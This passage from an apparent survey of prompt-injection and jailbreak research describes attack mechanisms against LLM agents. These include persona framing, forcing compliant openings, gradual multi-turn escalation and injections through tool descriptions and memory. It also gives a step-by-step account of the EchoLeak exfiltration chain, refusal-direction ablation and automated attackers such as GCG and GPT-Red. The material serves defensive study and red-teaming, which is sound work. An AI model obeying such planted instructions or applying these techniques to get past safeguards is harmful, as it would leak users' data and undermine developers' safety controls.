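Post-training gives a model a default role as a helpful assistant with certain rules, and much of its safe behaviour depends on that role. But pretraining also taught it to write as almost any character. An attacker can use this ability to have the model play someone other than the assistant, or to set the request in an imagined world where the usual rules don't apply.

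The planted email might tell the assistant that it is now a mail-forwarding program with no restrictions, or that it is running in a test environment where no messages are delivered. It could also ask for a story in which an assistant sends the notes. In the *AUTOPI* tests, an attack succeeded in a banking scenario by asking for a script in which the assistant carried out the attacker's goal.

A false situation can be hard to distinguish from a false reason. PIAtlas classifies a claim about the real world, such as an audit that needs the notes, as a reason, and a claim that changes the model's identity or environment as a situation.

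Damianakis and Psounis cite a study that found a direction in a model's activations corresponding to its default assistant persona. Capping the activations along this direction made the model better at resisting jailbreaks that relied on personas. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the activations directly and the model's behaviour changed too.

The corresponding defence is to train the model to make the same decision about a request whether it is made directly or through a story or role. Developers of a general chatbot have to do this carefully, because users may legitimately want villains in their fiction. An email assistant has little need to play other characters, so its developers can restrict personas much more tightly.

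### Constraining the response

A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. In pretraining data, an answer that opens by agreeing usually goes on to give what was asked for. An attacker can therefore try to control the opening of the model's answer so that the model continues by complying. Lin and colleagues point out that this tendency to continue text comes from pretraining, so even models with no instruction training have it.

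Besides dictating the model's first words, an attacker can forbid it to refuse or ask for confirmation. The attacker can also demand a rigid format that leaves no room for an objection. For example, the planted email might require the assistant to answer with only a completed send command. One line that worked in the *AUTOPI* tests told the agent to say it couldn't help and then carry on with the task anyway.

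Two findings that Damianakis and Psounis cite help explain why such constraints work. Models encode whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, so an attack may suppress the refusal without making the request look any safer. In the jailbreak with the hidden letters, the model refused only after finishing its sentence, because its tendency to write grammatical text delayed the refusal. A late refusal still limits the damage in a chat, but it is useless if the email assistant has already sent the notes.

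Defences against this mechanism mostly act on the output. A classifier can inspect the response before it reaches anyone, and the application can check that a tool command has a permitted form. Some model providers let developers write the opening words of a reply, and restricting that feature removes the most direct way to force an opening.

### Why attacks combine mechanisms

Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks. A template is a reusable text with a gap for the attacker's request. The median template used two of the six mechanisms and three techniques. About 77% used one or two mechanisms, and none used more than five. They labelled 99% of the templates with the first mechanism, because every injection contains an instruction and even a plain command counts as using that mechanism. The typical template therefore adds only one other mechanism to a command.

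One reason to combine techniques is that they solve different problems. Obfuscation may get a message past a filter, but it does nothing to make the model comply. Of the 252 templates that used obfuscation, only four used no other technique. The same was true of three of the 391 templates that constrained the response.

The standard attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and personal tasks, combines several techniques in a few sentences. It puts the message inside a tag that marks it as a notice to the model, writes in the user's name, adds a step to the user's task and labels that step important. A similar email to the assistant might look like a notice from the mail application, cite a records policy and forbid asking the user for approval. A filter that removed the fake notice formatting would leave the policy citation and the ban on asking for approval intact.

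Attackers combine more mechanisms when they face a live defence. The researchers also labelled 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, the public contest against an email assistant. Summing the shares of templates that used each mechanism gives an average of about 3.3 mechanisms per template, compared with 1.9 in the benchmarks. Obfuscation appeared in 69% of the contest templates, against 5% in the benchmarks, probably because the contest's defences included filters. Most submissions to the contest failed, however, so how often a mechanism appears doesn't indicate how well it worked.

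Attacks on real products have needed fewer mechanisms. Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 publicly disclosed incidents and found that none used more than three. A theft of data through Slack's AI, for example, combined an instruction phrased as a statement with a fake error message. The sample is small, and in many of the incidents the clever part was getting the text to the model or hiding it from people.

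Combining techniques also makes test results harder to interpret. If the email succeeds when it contains the fake notice, the records policy and the ban on asking for approval, a tester can't tell which part mattered. To find out, the tester has to remove one part at a time and repeat the test, and even then two parts may work only together.

A different approach is to restrict what the agent can do, however persuasive the text. Damianakis and Psounis took attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3.6-35B and replayed them against three such defences. Across 351 scenarios, between 2.6% and 8.3% of the attacks still worked, depending on the defence. The researchers didn't adapt the attacks to the defences, so an attacker who did would probably succeed more often. The defences also cut the agent's success at its ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points, which is a large loss for an assistant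 meant to be useful.

### Gradual attacks over several turns

An attacker who can hold a conversation can escalate gradually, with each request going only slightly further than the one before. Damianakis and Psounis classify the best-known attack of this kind, Crescendo, under the persuasion technique they call commitment. The attacker gets the model to agree to something small and then presents the real request as the natural next step.

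A gradual attack can work because each time a model replies, it normally receives the conversation so far as input, including its own earlier answers. Lin and colleagues describe how a few examples in the input can set a pattern that the model then follows, and one attack in their survey uses examples of increasing risk. In a gradual attack, the model's own replies seem to serve as those examples.

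Suppose someone with temporary access to the user's account asks the email assistant whether it can send mail. They then have it send a public agenda to an outside address, then the agenda with a few comments from the meeting, and finally the full notes. The last request differs very little from one the assistant has already carried out.

An outsider who can only send emails has a harder time working up from a small request to a large one, because they don't see the replies and the assistant may not connect one message with the next. They can still put both requests in a single email, with the small one first. If the assistant reads a whole thread at once, they can also spread the requests over several messages.

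Gradual attacks can be short. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 master's students attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The 1,364 conversations contained an average of 2.95 adversarial prompts each. Not all of them were gradual, and results from such a small model are weak evidence of how well the strongest models resist. But the paper also makes a more widely applicable argument, that a filter looking for harmful content finds little to flag in the middle of a gradual attack because the harm becomes explicit only near the end.

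A filter that scores each message separately may therefore pass every step. Judging the whole conversation should work better, and so should judging actions instead of words. If the user must approve all mail to unfamiliar outside addresses, and the intruder can't give that approval, the attack on the meeting notes stops at the public agenda, before anything confidential has left.

PIAtlas labels each turn separately and treats the order of turns as part of delivery. This keeps its categories tidy, but the separate labels could miss the steady escalation across turns that makes the attack work. They could also miss how attacks work when they split a forbidden question into harmless parts and ask them one at a time, which PIAtlas treats as obfuscation in each turn.

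### How literally to take the six decisions

Damianakis and Psounis call the six mechanisms a heuristic for describing how a model behaves. They don't claim that the model contains six components or handles the decisions in a fixed order. The interpretability findings come from separate studies of particular attacks, and no study has tested all six decisions together in one model.

PIAtlas classifies a fake tag that attributes a message to the user as faking the source, but classifies the same claim in ordinary prose as giving a reason. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* found that plain statements about who wrote a text shifted the same internal representation that real tags produce. This casts doubt on the distinction, because models may process at least some claims of identity in the same way whether they come as tags or as prose.

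PIAtlas's rules call for merging two classes if models read both parts of the text in a single decision. The evidence doesn't show that they do, since nothing in it suggests that models treat deadlines or flattery as information about the source. Moving impersonation from one class to the other might be enough.

Researchers who sort attacks by mechanism also use different categories. Giarrusso and colleagues have seven families instead of six. They group writing in capital letters with claims that the model is in administrator mode, because both simulate authority. PIAtlas puts capital letters under the instruction and claims of administrator mode under the situation. Either choice is reasonable, and only experiments on models could show which better matches what happens inside them.

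The six-part account can still be useful for finding attacks. Damianakis and Psounis used PIAtlas as a guide and found successful attacks against Qwen3.6-35B with each of the six mechanisms. Their main method succeeded against Claude Haiku 5.5 in only 6 of 97 scenarios, but those successes included five of the six mechanisms. A single text can have several labels, so these results don't prove that each mechanism works by itself, but they give testers a reason to try all six, even on a model that resists most attacks.

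## Which attacks depend on something other than wording?

An attack can depend on how text reaches a model and on what the surrounding software allows. For example, even a persuasive planted email can't make an assistant leak the meeting notes unless the assistant reads the email, can open the notes and has some way to send them out. Some attacks contain no readable text, and others need access to the model itself.

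### Routes into an agent

An indirect prompt injection can arrive through anything an agent reads. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists emails, web pages, database records and responses from other software among the possible sources. An email assistant with a few extra tools can receive an injection through at least seven routes.

| Route | What the attacker does |
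|---|---|
| Email | Sends the user a message |
| Web page | Publishes text on a page that the assistant opens |
| Retrieved document | Puts text in a shared folder that the assistant searches |
| Tool output | Writes text into a record that a tool returns, such as a calendar invitation |
| Tool description | Offers a tool whose description, which the model reads when choosing tools, contains an instruction |
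| Stored memory | Gets the assistant to save an instruction that it will read again in later sessions |
| Message from another agent | Takes over an agent that passes its results to the assistant |

Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one in 100,000.

An attack's success can depend more on the channel it arrives through than on the model it targets. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran the agent OpenClaw on a live machine with test accounts for email, chat and cryptocurrency. They tried 169 attacks, some of which aimed to send a summary of the inbox to an outsider. Between 10.7% and 29.6% succeeded, depending on the model. All 15 attacks sent through group chats worked on all five models, apparently because the software passed other people's messages to the model as if the user had written them. Only 18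 attacks in total succeeded against the most resistant model, so without group chat its failure rate would have been about 2%.

An injection's position can also matter. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), the same text succeeded in 60% of trials when it arrived with the first tool result, 20% with the second and 10% with the third. It never succeeded at the fourth or fifth, possibly because the agent often finished before then. The experiment ran 20 trials per position on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the exact rates mean little for current agents. But a tester who tries only one position could easily miss a fault.

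The model reads tool descriptions before it acts, unlike tool results, so a malicious description can affect how the agent uses other tools even if the agent never runs the malicious one. An attacker might write in a calendar tool's description that all outgoing mail has to go through a certain address. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks on 20 configurations of models that are now old, using tools from 45 real servers, and found an average success rate of 36.5%.

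Wang and colleagues also moved attack texts written for tool results into tool descriptions, where their success rate fell almost to zero. They think this is because the texts gave an order without specifying when to carry it out. A tester who moves an attack to a new route may therefore have to rewrite it before concluding that the route is safe.

Attacks through memory are harder to trace. The assistant might save a false rule from an email, such as where to send notes, and follow it weeks later, after the user has deleted the email. A retest on a fresh account would miss this. Messages from other agents cause a similar problem, since the assistant may see only another agent's summary of the malicious text. A filter on incoming email never inspects that summary.

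Users may not notice a successful attack by any of these routes. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) examined whether an agent's final reply gave any sign that it had obeyed an injection. This depended on whether the agent returned to the user's task afterwards. An attacker can make it do so, and the user then gets an ordinary inbox summary even though the notes are already gone.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

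If a program can only summarise text, an injected instruction can usually do no worse than spoil the summary. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The email assistant has all three, because it can read the notes, receive mail from strangers and send mail.

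Removing any one of them would prevent the theft but make the assistant less useful. Willison reports that vendors have mostly responded to such attacks by blocking the route by which stolen data leaves. He distrusts products that promise to catch 95% of injections. If an outsider sends twenty different messages and each has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, at least one will get through about 64% of the time.

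Blocking every leak is hard because an agent can leak data without sending email. A web address can contain the text of the notes, and a website's owner can see every address that browsers request from it. A link or an image in the assistant's reply may therefore be enough to leak the notes.

Checking actions before they happen looks more promising. Zhao and colleagues combined a text filter with a set of rules that allowed each tool call, blocked it or sent it to a person for approval. With one of the five models, the combination stopped every attack that would otherwise have succeeded and interrupted 1% of 899 tool calls in harmless work. However, they designed the defence for their own benchmark and warn against treating the result as a general safety claim.

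Willison's rule is about data theft, so an agent can follow it and still be dangerous. Zhao and colleagues' attacks also included changing security settings and transferring cryptocurrency, neither of which requires sending out private data.

### EchoLeak, step by step

Microsoft 365 Copilot couldn't send email by itself when researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, found a way to make it leak data. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe an attacker who could send an email to an employee but had no access to Copilot. The employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary work question. The attack then went through four steps:

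1. **Retrieval.** Copilot searched the employee's mail, files and chats for relevant material and found the attacker's email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the email had sections on many common office topics, so many different questions would bring it up.
2. **Injection.** The email got past Microsoft's classifier by appearing to address the employee. The model received the email alongside confidential material and followed an instruction to put the most sensitive information into a web address.
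3. **Display.** Copilot normally removed outside links from its replies, but its filter missed an alternative way of writing them. The address appeared as an image, which the employee's software tried to load without a click.
4. **Exit.** The software blocked images from unknown sites but trusted a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch outside addresses. That service requested the attacker's address, and the data went with it.

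The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the answer gave no hint of where the instructions had come from.

Ravia calls the central fault an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source directs the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. The safeguards checked for suspicious wording, outside links and unapproved sites, but none prevented an outsider's email from influencing what Copilot did with internal files.

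Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it. Willison lists earlier attacks of this type on more than a dozen products, going back to April 2023, so Reddy and Gujral seem to overstate EchoLeak's significance when they present it as the point at which prompt injection stopped being theoretical. EchoLeak was new mainly because the victim didn't have to click on anything or point Copilot to the malicious email.

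The repairs included stripping incoming outside content of the links and images that the attack had relied on. This blocks one route for leaking data, but a model that reads outside mail together with private files can still confuse instructions with data. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* records another command-injection flaw in the same product, since fixed, that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information.

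### Thirteen incidents

Damianakis and Psounis examined thirteen incidents disclosed from 2024 to 2026, including EchoLeak, and found no more than three of the six wording mechanisms in any one incident. All thirteen contained an instruction, and five also faked its source. No other mechanism appeared in more than two incidents, excluding variants that researchers demonstrated later. Four incidents needed only an instruction.

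Many attacks worked mainly because of how the instructions were delivered. The browser agent Comet followed a plain instruction that the attacker had put behind a spoiler tag on Reddit. In CamoLeak, an attack on GitHub Copilot Chat, the attacker put the instruction in a comment that GitHub didn't display to human reviewers, then extracted the stolen data one character at a time through image requests. In an attack on Claude's website, a link pre-filled the user's message, including text that the chat box didn't show.

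These tricks hide text from people but leave it readable to the model. A user could open the planted email, see a harmless message and ask the assistant to summarise it. Red teams therefore need to test what the software passes to the model, which may differ from what appears on the screen.

The thirteen cases are biased towards systems connected to tools, and most are demonstrations by security researchers, who may choose different methods from criminals. Still, they suggest that a red team that tries a large collection of wordings through only one delivery route would miss many practical attacks.

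### Images and audio

An image can contain an instruction that a person could read. In a follow-up to the Comet attack, researchers put faint text in an image, and the agent read it from a screenshot. An attacker could also send the email assistant a scanned letter or a voice message that asks for the notes. Damianakis and Psounis classify such attacks by their wording and treat the image or recording as the means of delivery. A defender can extract the text or transcribe the speech and inspect the result like any other input.

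In a perturbation attack, the attacker makes many small changes to the pixels of an image or the samples of a recording. The attacker usually chooses them by computing which changes push an open-weight model's output in the desired direction. A person may notice only slight noise, and text extraction finds nothing because the perturbation contains no readable instruction.

Perturbations have attracted a lot of research. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) sorts 2,521 distinct attacks from published studies and puts 126 of them under image perturbations alone. Their practical importance is less clear, since *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) reports that perturbations take a lot of processing power to compute and that those computed on open models often fail on closed ones. A tester working on a closed email assistant would probably learn more from readable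 text in attachments than from perturbations.

Some image attacks use neither method. Kumar and colleagues added irrelevant but visible details to pictures, such as an unusual art style or facts in Swahili, and asked models simple questions about them. The models' reasoning became 1.5 to 2.7 times as long. The attack wastes computation without making the models produce harmful output, though it was tested with only 15 altered images.

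### Attacks on availability

Reasoning models write intermediate steps before they answer, and someone pays for those tokens even if the user never sees them. Kumar and colleagues planted puzzles in text that models had to read, along with a pretext for solving them. The models worked through the puzzles in their reasoning and then answered the user's question.

On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, this attack raised the average length of OpenAI o1's reasoning from about 160 tokens to 7,440, a 46-fold increase. o1 answered every question correctly with and without the attack. On FreshQA, another question set, the increase was only 13-fold, although the attack added almost as many tokens (about 6,600, compared with 7,300 on SQuAD). The 46-fold figure is large partly because the SQuAD questions needed very little reasoning without the attack. The number of added tokens is therefore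 more useful than the ratio for estimating costs.

Sudoku puzzles were more effective than International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which people find harder. Three models used an average of about 21,000 tokens on the Sudoku puzzles and about 8,900 on the Olympiad problems. Kumar and colleagues suggest that long tasks with many small, checkable steps encourage a model to keep backtracking.

Better models are not necessarily more resistant. Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for the older Claude 3.7. At $50 per million tokens, the price Kumar and colleagues give, those 3,900 tokens cost about 20 cents. That would hardly matter to a single user, but it could become expensive if thousands of agents read a page containing the puzzle.

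In some systems, the delay matters more than the cost. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes text placed in a robot's surroundings that makes its model reason for longer. Arbitrary text didn't reliably do this. The strongest triggers combined several demands, such as a calculation and an ethical conflict. *CODE* (2026) delivers the same type of attack through poisoned documents in a collection that a model searches.

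Ordinary harm scores miss all of this because the answer is correct and contains nothing forbidden. The three guardrail products that Kumar and colleagues tried didn't flag the attack either. Iyer and colleagues argue that a proper test would record the tokens, time and cost of each request and whether the answer was right, and would state how many requests the attacker can make. For the email assistant, a tester could compare the cost of summarising the same inbox with and without a planted puzzle.

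One defence is to limit how long the model can reason, but the user may get no summary if the model reaches that limit while working on the puzzle. Kumar and colleagues suggest using only the user's question, which the attacker can't edit, to estimate how much reasoning is needed. This would limit the total amount of reasoning, but the model could still use too much of it on the puzzle.

### Tests that use weights or activations

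Someone who runs a model on their own computer can change how it produces an answer without changing the prompt. The simplest place to intervene is decoding, when the software picks each token of the answer based on the probabilities the model gives it. In logit suppression, a tester blocks the tokens that usually begin a refusal, so the software has to pick something else. Iyer and colleagues cite a 96% success rate for this method. GCG, a well-known algorithm that searches for attack strings, succeeded 69% of the time on the same harmful requests.

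Testers can also change a model's activations while it runs. They compare its activations on requests it refuses with those on requests it answers, estimate the direction in which the two sets differ, and remove the component along that direction. If the model then answers requests it used to refuse, the refusals depended on that direction. Iyer and colleagues also mention published attacks in which a single change to the weights completely disabled safety training.

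Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Iyer and colleagues cite research by Qi and colleagues showing that this can damage a model's safety training even when nobody intends it to. A red team can deliberately cause this damage by training the model on examples of compliance, and measure how much data and computing power it takes to remove its refusals.

Such tests can reveal whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or has it but refuses to use it. Prompt tests can't reliably distinguish the two, since a model that refuses every request may still have the ability. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its filters and retrain it. For these models, a high refusal rate is weak evidence of what a determined user could get. It is more useful to measure what the model can do after someone with a given budget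 has tried to remove its safeguards.

The results still need careful interpretation. A model that has stopped refusing may give wrong or useless answers, so testers have to check the quality of the answers. If the fine-tuning examples contain dangerous information, the model may be repeating what the testers just taught it. If a modified model performs badly, the testers may have done the fine-tuning poorly.

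## How do automated attackers search for attacks that work?

A person who tests the email assistant by hand writes a message, watches what the assistant does, and rewrites the message if the assistant doesn't send out any notes. Most automated attackers follow the same loop. A program proposes an attack, runs the target on it, uses a judge to check whether the attack worked, and revises it based on the result. The loop ends when an attack succeeds or the attempts run out.

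How well the program can revise its attack depends on the feedback it gets. Learning only that the attack failed gives it almost no direction. The target's reply is more useful, because it may show whether the assistant overlooked the planted text or read it and warned the user. The target's probability scores are even more useful. If a change to the email raises the chance that the assistant obeys from one in a million to one in a thousand, the reply will probably look the same, but the scores will show progress. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes one attack that uses the target's probability scores and another that uses only its text.

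### Gradient search over tokens

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which dates from 2023, revises an attack one token at a time. The tester fixes a harmful request $x$ and the opening words $y$ of a compliant answer. GCG then looks for a string of extra tokens $s$ that makes this opening as likely as possible, by minimising

$$L(s) = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, s, y_{<i})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token of the opening. With 20 extra tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are two million ways to replace a single token, too many to test at every step. GCG therefore uses the model's weights to compute a gradient, which estimates how much each replacement would lower $L$. It tests a few hundred of the promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats.

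The resulting strings usually look like gibberish. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also rates GCG's diversity as low, meaning it produces fewer than ten variants for each goal.

AI agents have since started to improve the search algorithms themselves. In *Claudini*, researchers gave existing attack programs, including GCG, to the coding agent Claude Code and let it revise them. The new algorithms outperformed more than 30 earlier methods. *AgenticRed* (2026) searches over designs for a whole red-teaming system, whereas GCG searches over single attacks.

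### Rewriting, grids and libraries

PAIR, also from 2023, uses a language model to revise the attack. The attacking model receives the goal, its last attempt, the target's reply and the judge's score, then writes a new version. If the email assistant warns its user about a suspicious notice, the attacking model might rewrite the notice as a routine line in a project update. TAP adds branching by writing several revisions at each step. It discards any that have drifted from the goal before testing them on the target, then continues from those that score best. Both methods need only black-box access and produce readable text.

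Damianakis and Psounis consider AutoDojo the strongest public attacker of this kind against agents. They didn't test PAIR or TAP because the reported results of newer attackers are at least as good. But attackers that make small revisions rarely arrive at a completely different kind of attack.

Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a form of evolutionary search. The program keeps a grid of attacks, with types of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other, and stores the best attack found so far in each cell. It picks a stored attack, prompts a language model to rewrite it to fit another cell, and runs the new version. If the judge chooses the new attack over the one already in that cell, the new one replaces it.

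For the email assistant, one side of the grid might list goals, such as stealing notes or deleting a calendar entry, and the other might list styles of attack, such as fake notices. A fake notice that steals notes could then be the starting point for one that deletes an entry. The search keeps a weak attack if its cell contains nothing better, so one very successful style can't take over the whole grid. People have to choose the categories, though, and Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) note in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that Rainbow Teaming needs more of this preparation than their own method. An attack that fits none of the chosen styles has no cell of its own.

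Other attackers keep a library of strategies. AutoDAN-Turbo (2024) compares weaker attempts with stronger ones, has a model describe what made the difference, and retrieves the descriptions that seem relevant to a new request. PIMiner, a more recent attacker aimed at agents, builds its library once against a training target and reuses it unchanged. Reusing strategies reduces the number of attempts needed because each new scenario starts from strategies that have worked before, but it also favours those that worked most often. According to Damianakis and Psounis, two of PIMiner's seven strategies supply about 80% of the examples it gives to its attacking model.

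### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that earned a reward. Perez and colleagues used this method in a 2022 experiment. Training takes a lot of computing power, but afterwards the model can often write a strong attack on the first try. Damianakis and Psounis gave several attackers the same total computing power for training and attacking, and tested them against the open model Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo. Climbing the Hill, which its developers train against a series of increasingly resistant targets, had the highest success rate.

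Conversations are harder to learn because the attacker also has to know when to stop. Earlier interactive attackers asked a judge after each reply whether the attack had worked. A language-model judge can give different verdicts on the same reply, so an attacker that stops at the first "yes" sometimes stops because the judge was lenient, before the attack has worked. In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to decide for itself when to stop. When they rewarded only successful attacks, within one or two training updates the attacker either always stopped after one message or never stopped. They solved this by using labelled examples to teach it when to stop, separately from the reward for the attack.

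With one attempt per request, this attacker succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 76.0% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, using an average of three turns. The best rival that followed a plan written in advance reached 54.8% in seven turns. However, the team had trained its attacker on 80% of the AdvBench requests, so its result on 159 requests from HarmBench, a different collection, is a better guide. There it averaged 59.6% against four better-defended models, including GPT-6 Astra. The team had trained a separate version against each model, which takes far more access than most outsiders have.

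### GPT-Red

OpenAI has trained the largest published attacker of this kind. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for one of its production models. They trained GPT-Red by self-play, which means that the attacker and the models defending against it learn at the same time. Each round goes roughly as follows:

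1. The training software picks a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as sending a secret key to an outside server.
2. GPT-Red sees part of the task, usually the user's latest message and the text it may alter. It tests drafts on the defender and reads the results, which often include probabilities.
3. GPT-Red submits one final attack. If the attack breaks the rules of the threat model, it earns nothing.
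4. The software inserts the attack, and the defender continues with its task.
5. Both models receive their rewards, and the software updates them.

For indirect prompt injections, GPT-Red gets a reward if its attack achieves the goal. The defender gets one if it ignores the planted instruction and finishes the user's task. If finishing the task weren't required, an email assistant could get the reward every time by refusing to read any mail. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible. GPT-Red tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it. The software rejects jailbreaks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for something like a translation, since the answer would give the attacker nothing new.

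Each environment has its own threat model. GPT-Red is usually allowed to change one tool response or a few unimportant files, such as the body of an email, part of a web page or a downloaded report. It can't change the user's instruction files or how a tool works, and some environments also limit the length or format of the attack. A trained attacker will exploit any loophole that earns a reward, so without such limits it could learn to win in ways that no outsider could copy. Even with these limits, GPT-Red can rehearse against the defender and often see the defender's probabilities, unlike the outsider in the email example.

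The best-known result comes from a replica of a 2025 public contest in indirect prompt injection, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. GPT-Red had not seen the scenarios or goals in training. But Wallace and colleagues describe the measure as an average success rate, so the 13% may be the success rate of a typical human attack. The share of scenarios that at least one person broke could be higher.

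The ability to test drafts also explains some of the gap. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers when it had to write an attack without trying it on the target. Its success rate rose considerably once it could test drafts, though GPT-Red still did better. In a separate test of ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the harder ones. This suggests training matters most when the target is difficult.

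GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent from Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a simulation. It then got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. To change the price, it sent a message with fake metadata that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI reported the faults and was testing new safeguards when it published the result.

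OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to train GPT-5.6. After its attacks were added to the model's reinforcement learning, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. The improvement was especially large for fake chain-of-thought attacks, in which the planted text imitates the target's own reasoning. Resistance to these rose from 5.2% in GPT-5.1 to 95.9% in GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that the model kept its ordinary abilities and didn't simply refuse more requests.

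Resisting GPT-Red is weaker evidence that a model will resist attackers that search differently. Wallace and colleagues partly address this by training GPT-5.6 on the weakest half of a set of attacks and testing it on the strongest half, and by keeping whole types of task out of training. On these harder tests, resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. When GPT-Red made new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the replicated contest, fewer than 4% succeeded. The model also resisted all the human attacks from the original contest, though one was initially misgraded as a success.

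### Why attackers repeat themselves

An attacker that earns a reward only for success has no reason to vary its methods. Suppose it chooses attack $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, and that attack works with probability $p(a)$. Its expected reward is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,p(a) \le \max_a p(a)$$

so no mixture can beat always using the best attack. If a fake notice works on the email assistant 60% of the time, a records policy 50% and a French instruction 40%, an attacker that uses all three equally succeeds half the time. It does better by sending only the notice, although the developers then learn nothing about the other two faults.

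Training can also make the repetition permanent. If the attacker stops producing French instructions, it can no longer earn a reward for them, so nothing brings them back. Feng and colleagues saw this with their attacker's decision to stop. Once that decision had disappeared from the attempts, no adjustment of the reward could restore it.

Attackers can become repetitive even without training of this kind. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for attacks on GPT-5.1 across 200 direct and 200 indirect tasks. Without human guidance, it settled on a few templates, such as compliance policies and internal memos, that imitated institutional authority.

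Repetitive attacks can also be poor training material. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study that trained a defender on attacks clustered around two templates. The success rate of a different family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

One remedy is to reward variety directly. Beutel and colleagues first had a language model generate many goals, each with its own yes-or-no test for success, and trained an attacker to pursue all of them. The attacks covered many subjects but still relied on a few tactics. So the team had the attacker make a series of attempts, let it see the earlier ones, and rewarded it for succeeding in a different style. The weak point is how the program measures difference. Damianakis and Psounis point out that an attacker can satisfy many automatic measures by changing only the wording, for instance by putting new names and synonyms into the same fake notice.

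OpenAI relied on changing the defenders to keep GPT-Red's attacks varied. In early experiments with one defender, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against several models with different strengths rewarded it for finding each one's weaknesses. After a test with nine fixed defenders, Wallace and colleagues took the attacks that had beaten one model and tried them on the other eight, and many failed. Defenders that keep learning also help. Simple commands to ignore earlier instructions appeared early in training, while the fake chain-of-thought attacks emerged only later.

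This approach doesn't need a definition of what counts as a new technique, so it is harder to game than a score for variety. But the attacks will vary only as much as the defenders do. If all the defenders share a weakness, GPT-Red can keep using it until training removes it. The evidence that GPT-Red's attacks vary within a single environment is also informal, since it comes from the team reading the attacks.

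Google uses a more specific reward for Gemini 4. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google rewards its automated red-teamer for finding fundamentally different ways to manipulate the model, not for rewording old ones. This targets what developers need more directly than a measure of textual difference, provided the judge can recognise a new technique. A search can also avoid the problem by working through a published catalogue, as Damianakis and Psounis's own attacker does.

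Searching for more varied attacks usually lowers the success rate. Damianakis and Psounis cite ASPIRE, another automated red-teamer, which succeeded in 45.5% of cases when it only refined attacks that had worked and 40.0% when it only explored. But exploring found 81 distinct vulnerabilities, compared with 24 for refining, so a red team looking for faults to repair should generally accept the lower success rate.

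### Random seeds

Automated searches make many random choices, such as which stored attack to revise next. A number called the seed determines these choices, so changing the seed can make the same program produce very different results. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by attacking an agent running on GPT-4o-mini with Go-Explore, an algorithm that saves the situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further.

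Bhatt and colleagues compared two ways of deciding whether a situation was new, using five seeds for each. Individual runs produced between 0 and 16 alerts, with averages of 1.8 and 4.6 and standard deviations of 1.3 and 6.0, respectively. The difference between the averages is only about one standard error, so someone who ran a single seed of each could easily have picked the wrong winner. Alerts are also a crude measure, since Bhatt and colleagues estimate that 70–90% of them were false.

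The same study provides evidence that bonus rewards made the search worse, but the evidence is weak by the study's own standard. In one comparison, bonus rewards cut the alerts from 16 to 1, but that comparison used only the seed that had produced the unusually high 16.

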